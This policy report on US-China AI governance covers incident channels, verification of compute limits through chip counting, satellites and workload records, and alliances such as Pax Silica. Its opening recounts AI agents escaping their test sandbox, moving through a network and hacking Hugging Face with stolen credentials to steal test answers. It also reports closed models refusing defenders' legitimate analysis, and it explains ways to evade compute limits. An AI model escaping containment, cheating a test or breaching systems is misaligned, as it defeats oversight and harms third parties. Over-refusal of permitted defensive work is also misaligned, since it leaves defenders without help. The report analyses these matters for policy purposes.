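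1. They found an unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get out of their isolated environment.
2. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a computer with internet access.
3. They guessed that Hugging Face, the website for sharing models, might hold the answers to the test.
4. They broke into Hugging Face with stolen passwords and more unknown flaws, and took answers from its main database.

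About 700 agents took part, according to Lim and Kok. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, the Washington Examiner reports in *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but that nobody knew which model it used. The company had already told the police. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

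OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, counts the delay from the weekend of the attack. According to Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, Reuters reported that OpenAI had not noticed for over a week, long after the FBI knew of the attack. Smith, in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, five weeks after the admission.

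The table shows what an incident channel could have carried at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Washington could have told Beijing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents used Artifactory to send each other messages | Nothing urgent; a subject for routine exchange | OpenAI |
| Early July | Agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage | The same, or an early warning about the software | OpenAI |
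| 9–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing yet about the cause | Washington Examiner |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face told the police and the public | An AI system has attacked an American company; source unknown | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI named its models | The source was a test at OpenAI, and the break-in is over | OpenAI |
| 28 July | OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used accounts on four other services | Technical details, and whether any Chinese users were affected | OpenAI |
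| 26 August | Outside researchers published their review | Findings for a joint review | Wijk and colleagues |

Under Elmgren and Koh's plan, OpenAI would have told CAISI, the State Department would have passed the news to China's foreign ministry, and the Cyberspace Administration could have warned Chinese companies. Their definition probably would not have required any of this. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion, which reached only a limited set of internal data and needed no large-scale response, and no Chinese victim is known.

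A better trigger would be loss of control. A government would send a notice whenever an AI system is acting on other people's networks without permission and its developer either cannot be identified or has not confirmed that the system has stopped. Under that rule, a notice would have been sent by about 16 July. Governments would also send more notices about minor events, but handling them regularly would keep officials on both sides in practice.

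The case would have been much more dangerous if the answers had been on a Chinese website. Beijing would have seen hundreds of agents attacking from abroad over a weekend, and it might have waited until 21 July to learn whose they were. Even a perfect line of communication between the two governments could not have shortened that wait, because the delay was inside OpenAI. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal leaves out the private sector.

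Washington would also have had to withhold details of the flaw in Artifactory until its maker had fixed it, because telling China sooner would have given Chinese hackers a way into every company that used the program. The first notices should therefore describe only what the AI is doing, and later ones should explain how it got in once a fix is available.

### Would anyone answer?

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that diplomatic messages were too slow. The Soviet embassy in Washington still relied on a messenger to take its telegrams to Western Union, according to Lawfare. American officials hoped a direct link would prevent "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings" (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). Leaders later used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

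An AI hotline would differ most from the nuclear one in what the people at each end know. A president using the nuclear hotline could say what his own country's missiles were doing, but neither Trump nor Xi knows what a company's AI agents are doing during a test. An AI channel therefore needs engineers on the line and companies that report to them.

China has also treated its hotlines to Washington differently from how Moscow treated its own. The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a military line since 2008. According to Elmgren and Koh, China did not answer American calls after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. But the military line reportedly helped reassure China during a war scare in 2020. Lawfare points out that most crisis communication is secret, so the public record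 may include more of the failures than the successes.

This history is a reason to use the AI channel for routine business. If officials discuss minor faults on it every month, Beijing would lose something useful by closing it in a dispute over Taiwan, while it could ignore an idle channel without losing anything.

### Objections to talking

Some critics fear that talks will leak secrets. This is a serious objection to joint tests of cyber or biological abilities, and to inspections that reveal a data centre's security measures. It is weaker against incident notices, which can leave out how a model works, although they reveal how closely a government watches its companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes.

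Others worry that Beijing will demand weaker chip controls in exchange for taking part. Elmgren and Koh accept that China has sought concessions in this way before, and think the best protection is for both governments to fear AI accidents about equally. There are some signs that they do. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Mythos alarmed officials in Washington.

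MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the AI talks. So would Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls and thinks they are compatible with cooperation on safety. But China Daily reported that the two governments held their September exchange on AI within trade consultations, and the same negotiators have bargained over export controls before. The talks do not seem to have softened American policy so far, since Washington tightened its rule on remote access in November while they were under way. The risk of concessions on export controls will be greater if the two sides start bargaining over a permanent trade deal.

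The third complaint is that talks produce only statements. Neither country can check the other's promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and MacCarthy and Schonander themselves say that neither side made its policy depend on the other's, which they see as a strength. They want each government to explain how it is handling a risk and learn from the other, without trading restrictions, and they consider anything like arms control premature. McGuire wants more, including limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

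The sceptics have a point about nuclear weapons, because a promise that each side would have kept anyway changes little. An incident channel is easier to judge, because either side can send a test message and see how long the other takes to reply and whether the person replying understands it.

### What have Track 2 dialogues produced?

Track 2 dialogues are talks between scholars, former officials or companies with no authority to commit their governments. The longest-running one between the United States and China on AI and security, held by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, began in October 2019. It had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The two institutions have also published three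 reports on AI terminology.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of these talks with preparing the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Brookings is judging its own project, and others credit the official meeting in Geneva. Both could have contributed, since scholars can work out an acceptable idea years before officials are ready to adopt it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and the West. Their 2024 statement from Beijing warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" (quoted in christian.r, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). Participants at a later meeting in Venice identified verification as a subject for joint research, before Bucknall and colleagues reached a similar view. Companies also attend some wider meetings. *Singapore Consensus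 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists participants from Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Lab alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

These dialogues have mostly produced shared vocabulary, research priorities and personal contacts. None of that binds a government or a company, and there is little evidence that it has changed how anyone builds AI. The vocabulary may be the most useful part, because the incident channel still has no public definition of an incident. Scholars who have spent years comparing Chinese and English terms could draft a definition and test it on the Hugging Face case before officials need it in an emergency.

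## Could the two countries verify a limit on advanced AI?

The United States and China could probably verify a limit on the largest training runs after several years of preparation, if each let the other's inspectors into its data centres. They could not do so reliably today. A much lower limit would be far harder to check, because a developer could break it with a few hundred chips. So far, neither government has asked for a limit that would need checking.

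### What would a limit cover?

A limit could apply to the number of operations used to train a model, the number of AI chips at a site or in a country, a model's abilities, or particular uses such as choosing military targets. Most detailed proposals start with the first two. Chips are much easier to track than software because few companies can make them, and large numbers of them need a lot of electricity and cooling. Anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them quickly and store them on a few disks.

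Limits on what AI models can do would address the danger more directly, but inspectors would have to know that the model they tested was the one in use and that it had not deliberately underperformed. Limits on how AI is used can be even harder to verify. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect that rules on AI in weapons would be only partly verifiable even after five years of serious work, because such weapons are mobile and secret.

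Proposed limits on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Two other proposals would set the limit at 10²⁷, about 15 times the estimated training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would also check training code against a list of approved techniques.

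### How many chips would a banned run need?

The number of chips depends on how long the cheater is willing to wait:

chips = operations in the run ÷ (speed × share of speed used × seconds)

For a run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days:

1. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second at 40% use.
2. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip does about 3 × 10²¹ operations.
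3. The run needs about 320,000 chips.

These chips would draw about 480 megawatts if they were as efficient as those in the first Colossus, and would have four times the compute of China's Horinger data centre. No country could easily hide a site that large. But 80,000 chips would be enough if they ran for a full year.

A government could also cheat by using existing data centres that are already known. On rough estimates of each country's total, the training run would use about 8% of China's AI compute for 90 days, but only 1% of America's. To rule it out, inspectors would have to account for 99% of American AI computing time, so in this respect the United States would be harder to check than China.

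### What can satellites see?

Satellites can reliably find AI data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A site of that size needs rows of cooling towers, which look unusual beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

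| Limit on one training run | Where the number comes from | Chips needed for 90 days | Visible on one site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty | 320 | No |
| 10²⁵ | EU threshold for extra safety duties | 3,200 | Not reliably |
| 10²⁶ | California threshold for safety reporting | 32,000 | Yes, unless well hidden |
| 10²⁷ | Two proposed bans | 320,000 | Yes |

Deliberate hiding makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that about a million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips have no traceable owner, three times as many as the example needs.

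### Better algorithms and scattered training

Any fixed limit becomes less useful as training methods improve. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after five years 10,000 chips could produce what once took 320,000, and satellites could barely detect a site that size. The limit would have to keep falling, which would make it harder to check. A training limit also does little about models that improve by reasoning for longer when they run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check limits on research itself, but warns that such work could also guide evaders.

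A cheater could also spread a training run over many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, sends the others a compressed summary of the changes, and continues from the average of all the sites' changes. Because the sites rarely communicate, ordinary internet connections are fast enough. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters trained this way on volunteers' computers.

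Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training runs split across sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each. A run of 10²⁴ operations needed two sites and $1.6 million of hardware, and a run of 10²⁵ needed 34 sites and $31 million. A run of 10²⁶ needed 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, and the resulting model was only as good as one trained at a single site with a fifth of the compute. Splitting up training is therefore a cheap way to evade a low compute limit, but it becomes very wasteful as the limit rises.

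A government would probably prefer fewer, larger sites, because it would lose much less efficiency. It could split the 320,000 chips among 40 sites of 8,000, each just below the size that satellites reliably detect. Rahman recommends registering groups of chips by their total memory as well as their speed, because a shortage of memory is one of the main problems for small sites.

### The tools

Inspectors would have to check both that declared chips were doing what their owner said and that there were no undeclared chips (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). None of the tools below is reliable enough at both tasks to work alone. The ratings draw partly on Ansari (2026), *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and Avellar and Grunewald (2026), *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

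| Tool | Readiness | What it reveals | How a suspicious state might object | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and inspections | Usable now | Number and place of declared chips | Inspectors would learn how the site is protected | Ansari |
| Location checks on chips | About a year | Roughly where a working chip is | The supplier could track chips or switch them off | Avellar and Grunewald |
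| Workload records | Small pilots; about five years for full use | What the chips computed | Models, data or military secrets could leak | Harack and colleagues |
| Satellites and power data | Usable now for large sites | Large sites, but not what they compute | Handing over power records exposes other industries | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Hidden sites and false declarations | The programme is a cover for spying | Baker and colleagues |

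**Declarations and inspections.** Each country would list its chips by serial number and site. Inspectors would count a sample, and cameras would show whether chips left the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately. The sample need not be large. If a share f of the listed chips is missing, the chance that n random checks find at least one gap is

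1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips on a list are missing, checking a random sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, however long the list is. Owners could mail the sampled chips to an embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which Avellar and Grunewald consider cheaper than sending inspectors. But this method can't detect chips that were never listed.

Inspectors also have to make sure the chips are real. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on and verify each chip's identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

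In a **location check**, a trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with that key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives one millisecond after the server sends the message, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Engineers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Running the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

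Reply times vary even when a chip is where it should be, and each millisecond inspectors allow for this lets a smuggler move a chip another 100 kilometres away undetected. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) propose putting a fast 5G radio in the same package as the chip. In their simulations, the timing check always caught a chip relaying its replies from 300 kilometres away, whereas with ordinary 5G the chip had to be 2,000 kilometres away to be caught every time. Nobody has built the device yet.

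**Workload records.** The aim is to show that a data centre had no time left for a banned run:

1. The operator logs what each group of chips did and regularly saves fingerprints of the model during training.
2. Inspectors pick a few stretches at random and repeat them in a small data centre that both sides trust. If the results match the fingerprints, the log is probably accurate.
3. Power meters and taps on the network cables show whether the chips did more work than the log contains.
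4. Inspectors add up the time that remains unexplained. In the example it would have to stay below about 690 million chip-hours.

Engineers have so far tried verification only on a small scale. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo reports that it is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing has a government-funded team trying to defeat its tools on H100 servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors would have evidence without having to trust the chips. Ansari cites estimates that building a tamper-resistant meter into the chips would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take four more years to become common enough.

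Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler method that does not require inspectors to see code. Chips would work in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The chips could still answer users' questions, but training a large model across groups would be inefficient. Progress in training models across scattered chips will weaken this method too.

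Power records can point inspectors to a site but cannot prove what it does, because AI data centres, smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines all use electricity at a steady rate day and night.

**Whistleblowers** could expose a secret project. If 500 people know about it and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92%. With 50 people it is 22%, and it would be lower still for a small team chosen for its loyalty. Both countries punish people who pass state secrets to foreigners, so a treaty would have to protect such reports explicitly.

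### Back doors

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and cited American proposals to put tracking into exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing's suspicion is reasonable, because a chip that sends its location to an American server, or stops working without a foreign licence, would give Washington the kind of control that China fears. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, China will first encounter location checks as an American trade restriction, which could make it less willing to accept them in a treaty.

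Washington would have the same worry about records from Huawei's chips. Ansari considers a flaw that a government secretly adds during design or manufacture more serious than tampering with finished chips, because it affects a whole production run. Baker and colleagues favour cable taps and power sensors partly because the two countries could examine the devices together and fit them to existing chips from any maker.

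### Dependence makes chips countable

Inspectors can find missing chips only if they know how many exist. This is feasible at present because so few companies make leading AI chips, their memory and the machines that print the chips. Inspectors at a few factories could follow each chip from the wafer to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to track new chips today, and that governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection.

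A separate Chinese supply chain would make this much harder. The Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 are equivalent to an estimated 690,000 H100s, twice the number needed in the example. Many of them contain dies from TSMC, but inspectors would have to visit SMIC to count the rest. They would learn about SMIC's yields, which it keeps secret, and Chinese officials might expect Washington to use this information to tighten its export controls. China would also have to declare its smuggled chips, perhaps a third of its compute, and probably wouldn't do so without a promise that nobody would prosecute the buyers or cut off their suppliers.

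Export controls make verification easier in one way and harder in another. Scher and Thiergart note that the controls keep AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree to inspections. But the controls also encourage China to build factories that outsiders cannot monitor. China may overcome its memory shortage by 2030, while chips with built-in meters might not be common until the early 2030s. If the two countries want to count chips at the factory, they should therefore start before the better tools are ready.

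### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, measure radiation and count missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses that trained experts can check such measurements independently, and that no comparable test shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Counting chips is also a physical measurement, but it measures how much computing power a country has, not how dangerous the resulting AI systems are.

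Nuclear inspections have failed too. In the late 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked sites that governments had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. It then began to use all the information it could get about a country. Chip inspectors would also have to find undeclared sites, and if the limit is low, these would be easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

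Verification can improve before governments trust each other, as it did in nuclear arms control. Harack and colleagues say new methods of checking missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. A year later, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites to compare their methods. The United States and China could run a similar trial on a small civilian data centre, where neither would have to reveal much.

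Even perfect verification would not by itself make a limit acceptable to both countries. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan. According to an account that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A freeze on chip numbers today would likewise lock in the American lead in compute. A cap on the size of training runs would be fairer because it would apply equally to both countries.

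### Is a treaty feasible?

Supporters of verification think politics is a bigger obstacle than technology. Scher and Thiergart say verifying many AI agreements is likely feasible, even soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for immature tools. Harack and colleagues expect rules on data centres to be verifiable after five years of serious effort, even assuming that training spread across many sites works well and algorithms improve fast. amodo, which stands to gain from work on verification, reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for slowing AI development.

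Some Chinese scholars are also interested in verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could allow more cooperation. It calls for the two countries to develop the tools in a way that both trust, but says that practical arrangements still need research and testing.

Sceptics doubt that governments can control computing. Ansari quotes Milton Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling every large network of computers. Ansari does not go that far, but finds that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. Another objection is that verification can be dangerous. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because openness about weapons can make a country easier to attack. For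 example, an inspector who learns how a data centre is cooled and guarded could use that knowledge to sabotage it.

A long pause would be especially hard to verify. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and halt frontier development from 2035 to 2040, with training only in audited data centres. Gan points out that both would keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project could catch up faster each year. In Gan's example, a follower that needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause needs less than six after two years, so inspectors would have to detect cheating sooner.

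The sceptics are probably right about limits as low as 10²⁴, which would require inspectors to find a few hundred chips anywhere in a large country. They are less convincing about a limit of 10²⁷, because a cheater would have to divert hundreds of thousands of chips or hide dozens of substantial sites. But the five years that Harack and colleagues allow begin only when governments start serious work. If a crisis pushed Washington and Beijing into an agreement in 2027, they would have to check it mainly with inspectors, satellites and informants.

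## What part do other states and international bodies play?

Other countries strongly influence who gets chips, but have little influence over how the United States and China use them. Countries that make chips or host data centres could slow either power down, although most of them need both the United States and China. International bodies can collect evidence and agree on terms, but none has yet stopped either power from building anything.

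### Suppliers and hosts

Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each control steps in chip production that neither the United States nor China can soon replace. Any of them could in principle refuse to supply one side, but they have to consider American law and Chinese retaliation. Samsung and SK hynix, for example, run large memory-chip factories in China and need American permission to equip them.

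Countries that supply technology can be exposed to Chinese retaliation, as the Netherlands was in autumn 2025. The Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia packages there. Carmakers soon warned that they would have to stop production, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control.

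Taiwan has the most important factories but the weakest diplomatic position, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Its envoy to the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC) in Shenzhen called Taiwan an "indispensable partner in the progress of global AI", according to *APEC live* (2026). During the summit, Xi urged Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, criticised "arbitrary" export curbs during her brief visit.

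Countries that host data centres have less leverage, because they depend on chips that American companies design. The November chip rule singled out five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, over what Washington called a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would be diverted to China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The Gulf states had already accepted security conditions in return for chips, and they can offer American companies cheap energy and capital.

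The rule applied to Singapore even though it was a US partner. Singapore had signed a declaration on secure AI supply chains with the United States on 15 November, the day before Washington published the rule.

### What do members of Pax Silica gain and give up?

That declaration came from Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals to data centres. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists the Netherlands among the countries at the founding summit, but the Dutch joined only in June. ASML's large sales to China may be one reason they waited.

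The main benefit the *Pax Silica Declaration* offers members is a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. In return, members agree to reduce "excessive dependencies", act together against dumping and overcapacity, and help enforce one another's controls on sensitive technology. The declaration is not legally binding, and it never names China, though China is the obvious target.

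The ten governments that signed the November text, the San Francisco Declaration, went somewhat further. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed to protect both sensitive technologies and infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks. They also called for stronger enforcement of national controls and proposed five working groups. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (2026) reports that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days.

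Members have received little so far. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish that the department had spent any of this money. Even the full $250 million would be less than half a percent of the $60 billion that the International Energy Agency thinks is needed to supply rare earths for magnets from outside China.

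In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers the group the best available means of pursuing American technology policy, but warns that partners will lose interest without clear benefits. Critics he cites call it unfocused and too centred on the United States, and they question the absence of Canada and Mexico. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* recommends firmer incentives. For example, the US Defense Department could sign a 20-year contract to buy gallium from a new plant in Canada or Australia, which would reduce the risk of falling prices bankrupting the plant.

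In the Philippines, people near a planned Pax Silica industrial hub would bear much of the burden. Maxwell reports that the site would cover about 3,000 football fields and could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. More than 70 organisations oppose the project, partly because it could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

Participants in a July discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, said many members also want assurance that Washington will not cut off their access to American models. They have good reason to want it, because when the European Union signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June, an American order was still keeping foreign users from Anthropic's Fable model.

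In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' companies of a market. The point about markets is fair, since Chinese customers matter a great deal to toolmakers and memory companies. But China also favours its own partners. Its draft export controls would make licences easier to get for members of an AI organisation that it founded in July.

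### Russia and the European Union

Outside the United States and China, all countries combined have only 10–18% of the world's AI compute. The lower figure comes from the estimate Woodward and Rogoyski use for frontier systems, and the higher one from Epoch AI's count of chips delivered since 2022.

Russia is a minor producer of AI. Sberbank and Yandex build language models, but neither is near the frontier. The United States and its allies have blocked sales of advanced chips to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so Russian buyers rely on intermediaries, many of them in China and Hong Kong. Russia influences AI governance mostly through diplomacy, since it is a permanent member of the UN Security Council and can block agreement in arms talks that require consensus.

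On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, refined petroleum, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons, but does not mention AI. The leaders did promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, where the United States and China could ask Russia to join their 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons.

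The European Union has more to bargain with. ASML is Dutch, and France's Mistral develops language models, although European data centres still run mainly on American chips made in Taiwan. The EU wants to reduce that dependence without giving up its partners. The European Commission adopted a second Chips Act to strengthen Europe's own supply. Shortly afterwards, in June, its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented international cooperation as part of achieving "tech sovereignty".

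The EU can also influence AI companies through its market. Its AI Act places safety duties on developers of the most capable models if they offer them in Europe, wherever the developer is based. American and Chinese companies that want European customers therefore face some of the same rules without any agreement between their governments. But a company can withhold a model from Europe, and fear of falling behind makes strict rules harder to defend. The EU has already postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses by 16 months.

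### Which forums deal with AI?

The United Nations has created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, assesses evidence. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies in the panel's first report because they feared politicising it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, first held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026.

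In consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Many poorer countries have little advanced AI to restrict and want more of it, so any proposal for limits will probably also need to offer them access.

The US government takes part in UN discussions but distrusts global rules. It voted against the scientific panel's membership in February 2026, and the White House adviser it sent to Geneva stressed adoption and economic growth. It prefers coalitions that it leads, such as Pax Silica. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the United States and 34 other countries endorsed pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation at the coalition's June summit.

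Beijing supports the UN process and has also set up its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes as an independent body. Xi presented it as a response to developing countries' needs, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Ethiopia and Venezuela.

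WAICO's effectiveness is still unproven. China has offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, which is only about 1,000 a year for all of them. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that WAICO had no Western members and saw more display than firm commitment. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open-weight models.

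The international AI summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023, where the United States and China both signed the declaration. But in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain refused. A year later, India brought together governments and companies at its own summit, and signed the Pax Silica Declaration on the last day (Bhandari, 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*).

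| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Its findings, but no policy | Tanner and colleagues |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, with companies and researchers | No binding rules; one more session planned, in May 2027 | Tanner and colleagues |
| WAICO | 29 founding countries, including China and Russia | Its own programmes; no known power to limit members' AI | Xinhua |
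| AI summits | Governments, companies and others that the host invites | Voluntary declarations | Summit declarations |
| Autonomous weapons talks | 128 parties to a UN arms convention | Rules that could bind states, but only by consensus | Bot Mutiny |

### Rules on autonomous weapons

The arms talks come closest to producing rules. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person's approval. In Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 countries wanted new law on such weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pushed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

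The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties must all agree. After an all-night session on 21 November, Russian objections left only a weaker option, under which governments will "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from the United States and Israel as well. One diplomat said military powers had imposed many obstacles, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

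A consensus rule makes failure likely even when support is overwhelming. If each of 128 governments independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Governments influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a single determined opponent can still block the text.

China's stated position is more favourable to a ban than America's. In 2018 it said it would support banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It has since defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that a ban might cover few real systems. The American position is hard to reconcile with Bessent's statement, the day before the talks ended, that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Geneva talks gave both countries an opportunity to start turning that principle into law.

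### Can smaller states press the two towards an agreement?

International forums with broad membership can sometimes act without the great powers. Most of the world's governments joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, although the United States, China and Russia did not. The treaty still mattered because many of its members owned, made or used mines. Frontier AI is much more concentrated, so limits that applied to every country except the United States and China would leave nearly all the most capable models untouched. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a similar gap, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

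The participants in July's discussion therefore doubted that the UN would achieve much without US-China cooperation on specific problems, such as how to respond to an incident involving an open-weight model. One participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. It could do that without a broad political agreement, and Washington and Beijing could later use any definitions or reporting formats agreed there.

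Nuclear diplomacy is a more hopeful precedent. In 1958 Ireland proposed that the UN take up the spread of nuclear weapons, and its campaign helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later. Smaller states kept the issue on the agenda, but the treaty succeeded because the United States and the Soviet Union, which did much of the drafting, also wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

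Smaller states may contribute most to an AI agreement by helping to verify it. To count new chips, inspectors would need access to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and they could use ASML's records to learn where its chipmaking machines went. The governments concerned could offer that access before Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit. Beijing might not trust inspections run by American partners, so countries that work with both sides, such as Singapore, would be better placed to host the inspectors and a shared test site.

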